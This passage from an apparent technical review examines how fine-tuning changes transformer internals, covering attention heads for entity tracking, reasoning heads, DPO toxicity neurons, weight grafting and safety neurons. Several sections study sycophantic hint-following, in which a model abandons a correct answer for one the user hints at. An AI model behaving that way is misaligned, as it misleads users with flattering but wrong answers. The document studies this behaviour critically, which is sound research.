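V and W each have a 2/3 chance of being in a different head from U, so the chance that U's head carries neither V nor W is 2/3 × 2/3 = 4/9. The theorem guarantees the improvement in this case. Removing U's head also brings the error on task A to zero if the head carries W but not V, since W never appears in task A. The chance that some head's removal helps is therefore at least 2/3.

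The theorem shows that a fully trained model can contain a head that makes one of its tasks worse. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show this happens in SmolLM3 or any other real model. They gave the model its three signals ready-made and did not let the heads mix them. They also assumed noiseless data and very small starting weights. The conflict exists only because the model must use the same w₀ in both tasks, whereas a language model can tell from the prompt which task it faces and learn to ignore U when it is irrelevant. Large models may still contain such compromises where they cannot tell two tasks apart or lack the capacity to treat them differently. If such a compromise explains the gain in SmolLM3, removing the same heads should make the model clearly worse at something else, which Nguyen and colleagues have not yet tested.

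## Comparing a model before and after fine-tuning

The heads that Bair and colleagues located could have gained a new function during fine-tuning, or fine-tuning could have strengthened a function they already had. It could also have left those heads intact and changed how the rest of the network uses them.

These possibilities predict different results, which researchers can test because fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so a head's number refers to the same head in both models. If fine-tuning created a head's function, ablating the head in the pretrained model should not affect the task, and putting its old weights back into the fine-tuned model should remove the skill. If fine-tuning strengthened the head, ablating it should hurt task performance in both models, but more in the fine-tuned one. If fine-tuning routed the computation around a unit, the unit should keep its old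 weights but have less influence, and a small change elsewhere should restore the old behaviour.

### Entity tracking in four versions of Llama-7B

*Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (Prakash, Shaham and colleagues, 2024) reports the first detailed comparison of this kind in a full-size language model. Each prompt lists seven objects in seven lettered boxes, then asks what one of the boxes contains. Random guessing among the seven objects would be right 14% of the time. Llama-7B answers 66% of the questions correctly, and Vicuna, a version fine-tuned on user conversations, answers 67%. Goat and FLoat, two versions fine-tuned on arithmetic, reach 82%, although their training data included no questions about boxes. Goat's developers trained it with LoRA, and Prakash and colleagues trained FLoat on the same data without LoRA.

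The researchers used path patching to find the heads responsible in Llama-7B. They ran the model on a normal prompt and on one with random boxes, objects and question, then replaced what one head passes to another in the normal run with what it passes in the random run. If this changes the answer's probability from p to p′, the path's score is (p′ − p)/p. They started with the heads that directly affect the output and worked backwards, then pruned the result to 72 heads.

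The heads work in sequence. Some find the right object's position in the list, others carry that position to the last token, and 40 heads in later layers use it to find the object and copy it. Prakash and colleagues tested this by replacing the outputs of the position heads with those the same heads produced on another prompt. If the right object was third in that prompt, the model became more likely to name the third object in the original prompt.

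They then kept these 72 heads in each version and replaced every other head's output with its average. They also searched Goat and FLoat directly and found 175 heads in each. The table shows accuracy in percent.

| Model | All heads | 72 heads from Llama-7B | 175 heads from Goat | 175 heads from FLoat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 66 | 66 | 77 | 69 |
| Vicuna | 67 | 65 | 76 | 70 |
| Goat | 82 | 73 | 81 | 76 |
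| FLoat | 82 | 72 | 79 | 82 |

The original 72 heads preserve 88% to 89% of the arithmetic models' accuracy. Random sets of the same size score 0% to 1%, which is well below guessing. Keeping only a random set must therefore break the model, so this is a weak baseline. The 88% also includes accuracy that Llama-7B already had before fine-tuning. Goat gained 16 points from fine-tuning, and with only the original 72 heads it scores 7 points more than Llama-7B, so by this measure those heads alone account for less than half of the gain.

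Prakash and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning added heads to the chain, since the 175 heads in each arithmetic model include 54 of the original 72. But path patching has no natural cut-off, and they started from 200 heads in the arithmetic models and 90 in Llama-7B. In the table, Llama-7B scores 77% with only Goat's 175 heads running, which is higher than its score with all its heads. Many of the "added" heads could therefore do useful work before fine-tuning. Prakash and colleagues suspect that some of Llama-7B's other heads favour wrong answers. Running only Goat's 175 heads in both models shrinks the gap between Llama-7B and Goat from 16 points to 4, so fine-tuning may have improved Goat partly by weakening such heads. The evidence is mixed, because the gap between Llama-7B and FLoat is 13 points when only FLoat's heads are running.

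### Patching activations from one model into another

Prakash and colleagues introduced cross-model activation patching to find which step of the chain had improved. They ran Goat and Llama-7B on the same prompt and recorded the outputs of one group of Goat's heads. They replaced the outputs of the same heads in Llama-7B with these, let the rest of Llama-7B run as usual, and checked its answer. They repeated this for each group of heads, then did the same with FLoat.

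Patching in the outputs of Goat's heads that copy the object raised Llama-7B from 66% to about 82%, the level of the arithmetic models. Patching the heads that carry the position also helped considerably. Since Llama-7B could use the outputs of Goat's heads, the models must still represent this information in compatible ways.

The copying heads' outputs contain the answer, so patching them from Goat into Llama-7B gives Llama-7B the answer Goat found. The first result therefore shows only that Goat's improvement reaches the output through these heads, which may just be receiving better information from earlier layers. The gain from patching the position heads suggests that this is at least part of the explanation.

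### Putting the old weights back

Copying weights instead of activations can separate a change in a head from a change in its input. *Many Biases, One Circuit* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) uses this method to study a behaviour that people often blame on fine-tuning. A model answers a multiple-choice question correctly without a hint, but switches to a wrong option when the prompt hints at it, for example by saying that the user thinks the answer is B.

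They first located heads in fine-tuned models by resetting each head's output to what it would be without the hint. In three models with 7 to 9 billion weights, resetting the eight strongest heads together reversed 69% to 92% of the switches. Random sets of eight reversed at most 8%. They then copied the pretrained model's query and output weights for the main heads into the fine-tuned model. If fine-tuning had built the behaviour into these weights, the model should have followed hints less often, but it followed them about as often as before.

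Gupta and colleagues point out that a copied head still receives its input from the fine-tuned layers below. The test therefore rules out changes to the copied heads' own weights as the cause of the difference, but not changes elsewhere that affect the same heads.

Gupta and colleagues found such a change by comparing two late stages of training in two model series, Tulu-3 and OLMo-2. In the first stage, direct preference optimization (DPO), a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. The second stage is reinforcement learning, after which hints had a larger effect in 12 of 13 comparisons. They then ran the 8-billion-weight and 7-billion-weight models from each stage with the other stage's attention patterns in six middle layers. This swap moved the effect of a hint 61% to 73% of the way to its level in the other model. All the heads they had found attending to the hinted letter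 are in layers above those six.

The first controls for the Tulu model were unsatisfactory because random sets of layers that included one of the located heads moved the effect by 63% to 74%. Another 20 random sets of six layers per series, which excluded the layers containing the located heads, all moved the effect by less than 30%. Adjusting attention only in the heads that attend to the hinted letter moved the effect less than halfway in OLMo-2 and not at all in Tulu-3. Comparing only those heads before and after training would have missed most of the change.

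### The prompt format can make an old behaviour look new

Gupta and colleagues tested pretrained and fine-tuned versions of six model families in chat format, and fine-tuning seemed to make models follow hints more often in four of them. Most pretrained models rarely answer correctly in that format, so they have few correct answers that a hint could change. When both versions were tested in plain text, the increase disappeared or reversed in three of those four families.

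Llama-3.1-8B needed very little training to show the behaviour in chat format. After LoRA training on about 200 ordinary assistant examples without hints, it followed hints at least as often as a version trained on 939,000 examples. Resetting the eight heads located in Meta's chat version reversed 54% to 73% of the LoRA-trained model's switches, while resetting random heads reversed at most 3%. The small training set apparently made existing heads active in a new format.

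*Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) also found mostly the same heads before and after fine-tuning. Seven of the ten strongest early heads, which carry an opinion stated by the user, were the same in both models, as were nine of the ten strongest late heads, which retrieve the answer. The late heads had nearly the same effects as before, with a correlation of 0.96. A line relating the early heads' effects in the two models has a slope of 1.33, which suggests a typical increase of about a third. The ten strongest early heads in the fine-tuned model showed a larger increase, from an average effect of 0.051 to 0.116, but choosing heads because they are strong after fine-tuning exaggerates the increase.

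After fine-tuning, a model also seems to keep using pretrained heads to learn from examples in a prompt. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, gave models sentences labelled with arbitrary words, such as "foo" for pleasant experiences and "bar" for unpleasant ones. In the pretrained version of Qwen3-4B, about 20 heads attach the type of sentence to each label, and about 90 later heads retrieve the label that matches a new sentence. They report that the same heads still do the retrieval after instruction tuning.

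### Emergent heads in reasoning models

Park, Jeong and Kang (2025), in *Thinking Sparks!*, argue that training a model to reason creates new specialised heads. They compared Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with versions trained to write out long solutions to maths problems. For each model they built a circuit, a set of connections between heads and feed-forward layers that seem to matter for a task. The score of a connection from component u to component v is

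score = (z − z′) · g

where z is u's output on a "clean" prompt and z′ its output on a "corrupted" one. The vector g is the gradient of a measure of change in the model's output with respect to v's input, averaged over steps between the two prompts. A connection scores high if u's output differs between the prompts and v passes the difference on to the output. Park and colleagues kept the 5,000 connections with the highest scores and removed the weaker ones among them. A head is emergent if it is in the circuit of the trained model but not in that of the original, which had 56 heads.

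Supervised fine-tuning on written solutions produced 34 emergent heads. About half appeared within the first 100 training steps, and most of the 34 remained until the end. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) produced 19 or 20, depending on the training data. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that compares each solution's score with the average for 16 solutions to the same problem. During GRPO training, heads kept entering and leaving the circuit, and the number of new ones rose and fell with the reward. Park and colleagues conclude that supervised fine-tuning steadily adds heads, while GRPO adds heads provisionally and keeps those that increase the reward.

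The contrast may be due to the learning rate, which was 40 times higher for supervised fine-tuning (4 × 10⁻⁵) than for the main GRPO run (10⁻⁶). The contrast was also weaker in Llama-3.2-1B, where GRPO activated many more heads after step 500. Park and colleagues give no statistic for how closely the number of heads follows the reward. Ablating the heads that appear and disappear during training would be a better test of whether they contribute to the reward.

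The definition of an emergent head is a bigger problem, because a head counts as new even if it was just below the cut-off before training and just above it afterwards. Head 8 of layer 0 and head 1 of layer 5 count as emergent after supervised fine-tuning and after both GRPO runs. This overlap would be more likely if those heads already had some role before training.

The prompts also differ between the models. For the original model, the clean prompt contains the opening of its own textbook-style solution, and the corrupted prompt contains the opening of a reasoning model's solution, such as "Okay, so I have this problem". For the reasoning model, the two are reversed. The circuits may therefore differ because the models process different text. Park and colleagues' results show that this can happen. In Qwen3-8B, which can reason at length or answer directly, the circuit had many more heads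 when they turned reasoning off, although the weights were the same. *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) avoids the problem by comparing the top 1,000 connections of both models on identical prompts.

### Ablating the emergent heads

Park and colleagues tested whether emergent heads matter in two models that DeepSeek had trained on solutions written by its larger reasoning model. They set five to ten heads to zero at a time. The table shows percent accuracy, first for the 1.5-billion-weight model and then for the 7-billion-weight one. AIME and AMC are American maths competitions, and GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions. The "original model's heads" are only in the circuit of the model before reasoning training, and the trivia heads come from a circuit for general knowledge.

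| Heads set to zero | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | GPQA | AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.0 / 40.0 | 26.6 / 43.3 | 18.6 / 35.3 | 66.2 / 81.9 |
| Emergent heads | 26.6 / 53.3 | 16.6 / 46.6 | 17.1 / 35.8 | 59.0 / 78.3 |
| Original model's heads | 30.0 / 53.3 | 23.3 / 43.3 | 12.1 / 37.3 | 53.0 / 83.1 |
| Trivia heads | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.0 / 50.0 | 0.0 / 34.3 | 0.0 / 79.5 |

AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so the smaller model's drop from 30.0% to 26.6% amounts to one problem, which is within the standard error of about 8 points. In the larger model, removing the emergent heads raised the number of problems solved from 12 to 16. On GPQA and AMC, removing heads that had supposedly dropped out of the smaller model's circuit lowered its scores more than removing the emergent heads did. These results give little reason to think that the emergent heads have a special role in reasoning.

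Removing the trivia heads reduced all the smaller model's scores to zero, so some heads are necessary for any coherent answer, like the universal heads of Bair and colleagues. A control that removes random heads is therefore especially important, but Park and colleagues report none. They also replaced head outputs with averages in the smaller model, once for five emergent heads and once for five of the original model's heads. Each replacement lowered the AMC score from about 60% to about 50%.

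The most dramatic result also lacks a comparison with random heads. When the researchers zeroed up to about ten heads that had emerged during supervised fine-tuning, scores on three maths benchmarks, AIME 2024, AMC and MATH, fell almost to zero. Without that comparison, the fall may only mean that the intervention broke the model. It is also unclear which model they tested, because the scores they give for "no ablation" are exactly those of the original model before fine-tuning. If they removed the heads from that model, the result counts against their conclusion, because the supposedly new heads were already indispensable.

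In the original model, multiplying the activations of one set of emergent GRPO heads by 1.3 lowered the AIME score from 13.3% to 3.3%, and so did halving them. Both changes raised the score on MATH. If these heads supplied a reasoning skill, strengthening and weakening them should have had opposite effects.

### Synthetic tasks and small wrappers

In an artificial task, researchers know what the model learned before fine-tuning. Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, trained small transformers to do tasks such as counting the letter *a* in a string of letters. They then fine-tuned the models to count *b* instead. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so a model could give the right answer by counting *a* as before and adding one.

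Models that had seen few examples of counting *b* in pretraining tended to learn this shortcut. Jain and colleagues call the added step a wrapper. After fine-tuning with a small learning rate, removing 5 to 15 neurons restored much of the model's ability to count *a* and made it worse at the new task. A probe could also still recover the number of *a*s from the residual stream, so the small change had left the old skill in place.

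The wrapper is partly a product of the experiment, because the model could easily reuse its old skill on the fine-tuning data. When the learning rate for fine-tuning was ten times higher, the probe recovered the number of *a*s less well in some models. Fine-tuning can also produce a new skill. Models that had seen few examples of counting *b* could learn to count it properly, but only with the higher learning rate and with data in which reusing the old skill sometimes failed.

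Jain and colleagues also took models that write children's stories and fine-tuned them to stop including plot twists. One procedure reduced the share of stories with a twist to 12%, the same as in a model that had never seen stories with twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, 56% of the fine-tuned model's stories had a twist, compared with 31% of the other model's, so the fine-tuned model had kept something useful from pretraining. By 3,000 steps the difference had disappeared.

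### Toxicity neurons after preference training

The clearest case for rerouting came from a study of how DPO makes a model less toxic. If y₊ is the preferred continuation of a text and y₋ the rejected one, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[log(P(y₊)/P₀(y₊)) − log(P(y₋)/P₀(y₋))])

where P is the probability under the model in training, P₀ the probability under the original model, σ the function that turns a number into a probability, and β a constant. The loss falls when the preferred text becomes more likely, relative to the original model, than the rejected one.

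In *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024) applied this to GPT-2 medium, using polite and toxic continuations. Before that, they trained a probe to find a direction in the residual stream associated with toxicity and identified the 128 neurons whose output weights point most strongly in that direction. Some of these neurons directly promote swear words.

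DPO lowered the model's toxicity score from 0.453 to 0.208. The toxic neurons' weights hardly changed, but their activations fell. Lee and colleagues concluded that many small changes throughout the model had shifted the residual stream away from the values that activate these neurons. The toxic neurons were still in the model, and reactivating them made it toxic again.

DPO did lower the activation of toxic neurons, but this accounts for only part of the improvement. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) set the 256 most toxic neurons in the pre-DPO model to their average activations after DPO. If lower activation explained the whole effect, this should have made the model about as harmless as DPO does. The table gives the toxicity scores.

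| Model | Before DPO | 256 toxic neurons changed | All helpful shifts | After DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

The toxic neurons account for 24% of DPO's effect in GPT-2 medium, 16% in Mistral and about 3% in the other two models. Yang and colleagues attribute the rest to four groups of neurons, sorted by whether their output weights point towards or away from toxicity and whether their activations were positive or negative before DPO. Together, the groups contain every neuron whose shift during DPO made the stream less toxic, or 52% to 58% of all neurons. Setting each of these neurons to its average post-DPO activation roughly matched DPO or did better (fourth column).

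This match is partly built into the selection, because the groups leave out the neurons whose shifts made the stream more toxic. A second experiment is more convincing because it doesn't use the activations after DPO. Yang and colleagues changed the activations of 55% of neurons by 1%, in whichever direction reduced toxicity. This brought the toxicity score to DPO's level or below in all four models, though it also made the models' text match Wikipedia somewhat less closely. Very small shifts can therefore have a large combined effect. A method that ranks individual neurons and keeps the top few hundred will miss most of a change like this.

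### Weighing the three explanations

The evidence that fine-tuning mostly uses existing units is stronger than the evidence that it creates new ones. The tests on entity tracking and hints used direct interventions, and their results agree with signs that some skill neurons, the hallucination neurons and most language-specific neurons existed before fine-tuning. The case for new reasoning heads depends largely on a cut-off and on ablations without random controls.

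But researchers have mostly studied skills that the pretrained model already had, such as tracking objects in boxes (Llama-7B) and following hints in plain text. Researchers who study such skills are likely to find heads inherited from the pretrained model. The counting experiments suggest that the result could differ for a skill the pretrained model lacks, but nobody has yet run an equally careful test on a large model learning such a skill.

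*Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States* (2026) argues that training on reasoning reorganises a model's computation as a whole. It describes a written solution as a series of switches between hidden states, and finds that both the states and the switches are more distinct in reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion weights than in their base models. This is compatible with reasoning models inheriting their attention heads from the base models, since they could use the same heads in a different order.

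Strengthening and rerouting are also hard to separate. The heads that respond to hints kept their function, but earlier layers changed how strongly those heads affected the answer. For someone who wants to undo fine-tuning, where the change occurred matters more than whether the units already had their function before fine-tuning. Restoring these heads' old weights did almost nothing, because most of the change was elsewhere in the network.

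## Moving fine-tuned weights or activations into another model

Copying a few fine-tuned weights or activations into the pretrained model tests whether they are sufficient for a skill. This is a stricter test than ablation, because units can be necessary without being sufficient, as Bair and colleagues' task-specific heads were.

### Grafting a few thousand weights

Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 classification tasks and then built a hybrid model for each one. Every weight in the hybrid follows

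grafted weight = pretrained weight + m × (fine-tuned weight − pretrained weight)

where m is 1 for a weight that takes its fine-tuned value and 0 for one that keeps its pretrained value. The list of all the m's is called the mask.

There are too many possible masks to try them all, so Panigrahi and colleagues trained the mask. They began with one that selected the 0.001% of weights that fine-tuning had changed most, about 850 weights. For each weight in the model, they introduced a number S, where σ(S) sets how far the weight's mask value m moves from its starting value (0 or 1) towards the other. They then adjusted S over 100 gradient steps to reduce the hybrid's error on the training examples, keeping the pretrained and fine-tuned weights fixed. The final masks selected at most 0.01% of the weights, or fewer than 8,500.

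With 4,096 training examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy on all 12 tasks tested. The lowest share was on MNLI, where the grafted model scored 78.0% and the fine-tuned model 81.8%. With 64 examples per class, the grafted models kept at least 95% on 10 of 13 tasks and 93% or 94% on the other three. Grafting does not reproduce the fine-tuned model's behaviour exactly, since the two models gave the same answer on only 86.4% of MNLI examples.

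The result also held with much more training data. With up to 50,000 examples per class, Panigrahi and colleagues needed to graft only 0.03% of the weights, and the grafted model scored 88.9% on QNLI, against 91.8% for the fine-tuned model. For GPT-2 small, they needed 0.05%. They report that the GPT-2 grafts also kept at least 95% of the fine-tuned accuracy, but their figures for MNLI (67.6% against 72.3%) give 93.5%.

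### How much of the gain the graft recovers

Dividing the graft's score by the fine-tuned score gives credit for what the pretrained model could already do. A better measure, which Panigrahi and colleagues use in their multi-task experiments, is the share of the gain recovered:

(graft − pretrained) / (fine-tuned − pretrained)

The paper does not list pretrained scores for the single-task models, so the table instead uses scores from grafting a random 0.01% of weights. These must be very close to the pretrained scores, because grafting ten times as many random weights changed them by at most 0.2 points. For QQP, the task of deciding whether two questions mean the same thing, the score is F1 instead of accuracy.

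| Task | Random graft | Fine-tuned | Learned graft | Graft divided by fine-tuned | Share of gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | 77.8 | 92.3 | 92.4 | 100% | 101% |
| AG News | 65.8 | 92.7 | 91.1 | 98% | 94% |
| QNLI | 50.7 | 88.0 | 84.7 | 96% | 91% |
| QQP | 51.6 | 79.6 | 76.3 | 96% | 88% |

On SST-2, a graft that changed nothing would still keep 84% of the fine-tuned accuracy. The share of the fine-tuning gain that grafting recovers is lower than the headline figure on three of the four tasks, but still very high for one weight in 10,000. The rest of the gain seems to be spread across many more weights, since grafting a hundred times as many on QNLI raised accuracy only from 84.7% to 86.5%.

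Random grafts are a weak control because most weights hardly change in fine-tuning. Panigrahi and colleagues also grafted the weights with the highest Fisher information, a measure of how sensitive the pretrained model's predictions are to each weight. Grafting 0.01% of the weights this way gave 90.8% accuracy on SST-2 but only 65.1% on QNLI, where it recovered 39% of the gain from fine-tuning. Small grafts of the weights that changed most also did much worse than small grafts chosen by the learned mask.

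### Better calibration and performance on new data

The grafted models were less overconfident than the fully fine-tuned ones. Panigrahi and colleagues measured this with the expected calibration error, which groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. If a model is 95% confident in a group of answers and 85% are right, the gap is 10 points. On QNLI the error fell from 10.2 for the fine-tuned model to 1.0 for the graft, and on MNLI from 14.8 to 1.5. The improvement on QNLI cannot come from the pretrained model, since the random graft had an error of 34.5. More likely, full fine-tuning made the model overconfident by fitting every training example, whereas the graft's few thousand weights could not fit the training set perfectly.

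Grafts also did better than the full fine-tuned models on data unlike the training data. After fine-tuning on QNLI, the full model distinguished entailment from contradiction in SNLI, another dataset of sentence pairs, with 62.1% accuracy, while the graft reached 80.1%. After fine-tuning on opinions in news text (MPQA), the full model scored 77.6% on film reviews, about the same as the pretrained model, while the graft scored 84.6%. Grafting made little difference for smaller shifts, such as from one set of film reviews to another.

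Changing fewer weights does not fully explain these benefits. When Panigrahi and colleagues reset the selected weights to their pretrained values and trained only those, accuracy on QNLI rose to 87.4%, but accuracy on SNLI was 66.4%, far below the graft's. LoRA scored 57.9% on SNLI when its trainable weights numbered 0.05% of the model's total, while a graft of that size scored 79.7%. Part of that gap may be due to the different optimizer they used to train the LoRA models.

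### When sparse grafting fails

The results depended on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. The main experiments used stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. When Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned on a single task with AdamW, which is more common for language models, they found no small graft that performed well.

They did not explain the difference, but it may come from how AdamW scales its updates. It divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so weights with small gradients can move almost as far as those with large ones. This would spread the change over far more weights. Adding an L1 penalty on the total movement of the weights during fine-tuning made small grafts work again. The penalty is useful for training a model whose skills are easy to move, but it is little help with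 models already trained without it.

AdamW interfered less when the model learned eight tasks together, and small grafts worked for individual tasks even without a penalty. Panigrahi and colleagues speculate that having to do well on several tasks leads a model to keep the skills for each one separate.

### Whether learning the mask teaches the task

The mask is itself trained on labelled examples, so it might supply part of the skill. Specifying which 8,500 of 85 million weights to select takes about 125,000 bits, while the 8,192 training labels for QNLI contain at most 8,192 bits, so the mask has ample room to encode the information in the labels. It does not seem to memorise them, because the grafted models' accuracy on training and test data differed by only about one point. But training the mask could still add to the skill by selecting weight changes that happen to make the answers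 more accurate.

A direct control would be to train a mask for QNLI on weight changes unrelated to QNLI, such as those from a model fine-tuned on news topics, or on the real changes shuffled among the weights. If that graft also reached about 85%, the mask would account for most of the accuracy. Panigrahi and colleagues do not report such a test. They did apply one fixed mask to versions of the model saved at different points in fine-tuning. The graft's accuracy rose along with the model's before levelling off, so the mask needs the trained values to work.

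Later work provides a cleaner test by choosing weights without labels. In *Localize-and-Stitch*, He, Hu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 12 tasks and selected the 5% of weights that changed most for each. They grafted all 12 selections into one pretrained model, averaging the changes where selections overlapped. This model averaged 73.4%, compared with 81.1% for 12 separate fine-tuned models and 75.9% for a merged model that used learned masks covering 1% of weights per task. The selection could not have taught the model anything about the labels, so the fine-tuned weights must carry much of the skill. But 5% is 500 times as many weights as the 0.01% in the tiny grafts, which no label-free method has matched.

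He and colleagues also tested learned masks on GPT2-XL, which has about 1.5 billion weights. They trained each mask on other datasets with a similar purpose, so it could not learn from the test questions, though those datasets could still teach related skills. The grafts covered 1% of the weights and kept 95% of the fine-tuned scores on average. That average is less impressive than it looks because it includes points a model could get by guessing. On MMLU, where guessing gives 25%, the fine-tuned model scored only 27.3% and the graft 26.4%. He and colleagues give no pretrained scores, so one cannot calculate how much of the gain from fine-tuning the grafts kept.

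### Where the grafted weights are

A neuron in RoBERTa-base has 1,536 input and output weights, so the 8,500 grafted weights together would make up only five or six complete neurons. Grafting therefore does not support the idea that fine-tuning puts a skill into a few neurons that an engineer could move whole.

Panigrahi and colleagues found most of the grafted weights in the matrices that compute the attention heads' values, the neurons' input weights, and LayerNorm. For most tasks, the grafted weights were mainly in the middle layers. LayerNorm rescales a token's vector, then multiplies each entry by a trained weight and adds a trained constant. Changing one of a neuron's input weights directly affects only that neuron, but changing a LayerNorm weight affects every neuron or head that receives the vector, so a graft can change the activity of thousands of neurons without including any of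 those neurons' own weights.

In the larger selections made by He and colleagues, most of the weights must have been in the big attention and feed-forward matrices, although they describe these selections as lying predominantly in LayerNorm. RoBERTa-base has only about 38,000 LayerNorm weights and constants, which is less than 5% of a selection covering 1% of the model. Their charts show the proportion of each component that the mask selected, which was large for LayerNorm.

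A skill can be trained into parameters other than those where ordinary fine-tuning puts it. Training only the biases (BitFit) gave 87.8% on QNLI, almost the same as full fine-tuning, but grafting only the biases from a fully fine-tuned model did not work well.

### Overlap between tasks

To test whether different skills use different weights, Panigrahi and colleagues fine-tuned one model on eight tasks at once and then learned a separate mask for each. The masks overlapped very little, though those for similar tasks, such as two kinds of review or the sentence-inference datasets SNLI and MNLI, overlapped somewhat more. Grafting the weights for one task mostly helped that task and similar ones.

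Some of the benefits went in only one direction. For example, the weights for MRPC, a paraphrase dataset, helped on QQP, but those for QQP did not help on MRPC. Grafting the combined weights for a group of tasks recovered around 70% of the gain on those tasks and related ones, and about 80% after ten further steps of mask training. It helped much less on other tasks. The masks had not been trained to work together, so this is good evidence that they separate the skills to some extent.

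The masks in this experiment started empty. When they all started from the same weights, the ones that had changed most, they overlapped more, though each still worked best for its own kind of task.

He and colleagues compared masks from 12 separately fine-tuned models. For each pair, they divided the number of weights in both masks by the number in at least one. Most pairs scored below 5%, but two random masks covering 1% of weights each would score about 0.5%, so even an overlap of a few percent is well above chance. The masks for four sentiment tasks overlapped by more than 10%, and fine-tuning had changed the shared weights in almost the same direction.

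Low overlap could also arise if many different masks work for the same task and training finds only one of them, just as a sparse probe selects only some of a group of correlated neurons. Comparing masks for the same task would show whether this happens. Panigrahi and colleagues write that masks learned from different training sets for one task overlap a great deal, but give no figures.

Skills can interfere with each other when combined, even if their weights overlap little. In He and colleagues' experiment, a graft for classifying questions scored 91.8% on its own and 78.2% after they added the weights for the other 11 tasks. The MNLI score fell from 70.3% to 58.0%. Weights at different positions act on the same residual stream, so changing one set alters the input that another set receives.

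Panigrahi and colleagues avoided this problem when they taught a model three tasks in sequence. Ordinary training on topics and film reviews after QNLI lowered QNLI accuracy from 88.0% to 67.5%. Training only the weights selected for each new task, excluding any that earlier tasks had used, kept it at 86.5%. But they assembled a different hybrid for each test, containing only the weights for that task and earlier ones, so the later tasks' weights were absent when they tested QNLI.

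### Grafts in larger models

In 2025 and 2026, researchers tried to move harder skills between larger models. One approach adds the entire weight difference between a model and its fine-tuned version to a third model. *Leveraging Parameter Space Symmetries for Reasoning Skill Transfer in LLMs* (2025) warns that adding this difference can conflict with the recipient's weights and lower performance, especially when the models have diverged greatly.

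Shao and Wu (2025), in *Who Reasons in the Large Language Models?*, moved one type of matrix at a time, without learning a mask. The recipient was Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, and the donor was a version of it that DeepSeek had trained to reason at length. The table shows accuracy on the 30 problems of AIME 2024 and the average answer length.

| Matrices from the reasoning model | AIME 2024 | Tokens per answer |
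|---|---|---|
| None | 6.7% | 2,421 |
| Attention output | 20.0% | 5,418 |
| Attention queries, keys and values | 0.0% | 2,058 |
| Feed-forward layers | 0.0% | 15,532 |
| All (the reasoning model) | 23.3% | 11,892 |

Shao and Wu conclude that the attention output matrices, through which every head writes to the residual stream, are mainly responsible for reasoning. By the formula above, these matrices recover 80% of the gain, but that is only four of five additional problems, so chance could account for much of it. In a larger model, with 7 billion weights, moving the output matrices still made answers longer but did not notably improve performance on difficult maths.

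The failed grafts do not show that the other matrices play no part in reasoning. A graft can fail because the skill is elsewhere, but also because the new weights do not work with the rest of the model. With its feed-forward layers replaced, the model could no longer write and endlessly repeated phrases about walking speeds, probably because the new layers did not fit the old ones around them. Shao and Wu attribute the failure at 7 billion parameters to a similar mismatch, in the LayerNorm weights.

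Jin, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Ability Transfer and Recovery via Modularized Parameters Localization*, compared activations to choose which weights to move. They wanted to restore general science skills to Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a maths model, from the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They ran both models on the same science questions in nine languages and, for each language, selected the 1% of channels whose activations differed most between the models. A channel is one output number of a weight matrix, and selecting it also selects the row of weights that produces it. Across all nine languages, they selected 4.73% of the weights, which they then moved 40% of the way to their values in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

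The maths model's science accuracy rose from 12.3% to 16.0% after the transfer, while its maths accuracy stayed almost unchanged at 87.4%. The donor scored 25.5% on science, so the transfer recovered 28% of the difference. Other merging methods reached 13.0% to 13.4%. But the science questions come from GPQA, which has four options per question, so guessing would score about 25%. The donor did no better than guessing, and the maths model did much worse, which suggests that the maths model often failed to give an answer in the expected form. Jin and colleagues may have transferred some ability to answer multiple-choice questions in languages such as Thai and Swahili, but little or no scientific knowledge.

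Their analysis of channels fits this reading. The channels that differed most for maths and those that differed most for science overlapped by 68% in English and 81% in Arabic, while those for maths in English and Arabic overlapped by 25%. The channels therefore depend more on the language than on the subject, although Jin and colleagues call the abilities disentangled. Armstrong and colleagues found a similar contrast between languages and subjects in neurons.

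Only 4% to 6% of these channels were also among the 1% whose weights had changed most, compared with the 1% expected by chance. Searching for altered weights and searching for altered activations therefore identify largely different channels.

Selecting channels made little difference when Jin and colleagues merged three fine-tuned versions of LLaMA-2-13B, which had diverged from one another much less. Their method averaged 41.8% on maths, science and code, compared with 41.6% for adding the full weight differences.

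### Restoring safety by copying activations

Patching activations from one model into another avoids some of the problems of mismatched weights. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Safety Neurons in Large Language Models*, used this method to study how preference training makes a model refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B on ordinary conversations, then trained each with DPO to prefer harmless answers.

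They gave each neuron a change score. If a and a′ are its activations in the models before and after DPO on the same token, the score is

√(average of (a − a′)²)

over all the tokens of the answers that the earlier model wrote. Differences of 0.1, −0.1, 0.3 and −0.3 on four tokens, for example, give √0.05, or about 0.22. They called the 20,000 neurons with the highest scores safety neurons. That is 5.7% of the neurons in Llama 2, 4.4% in Mistral and 2.9% in Gemma.

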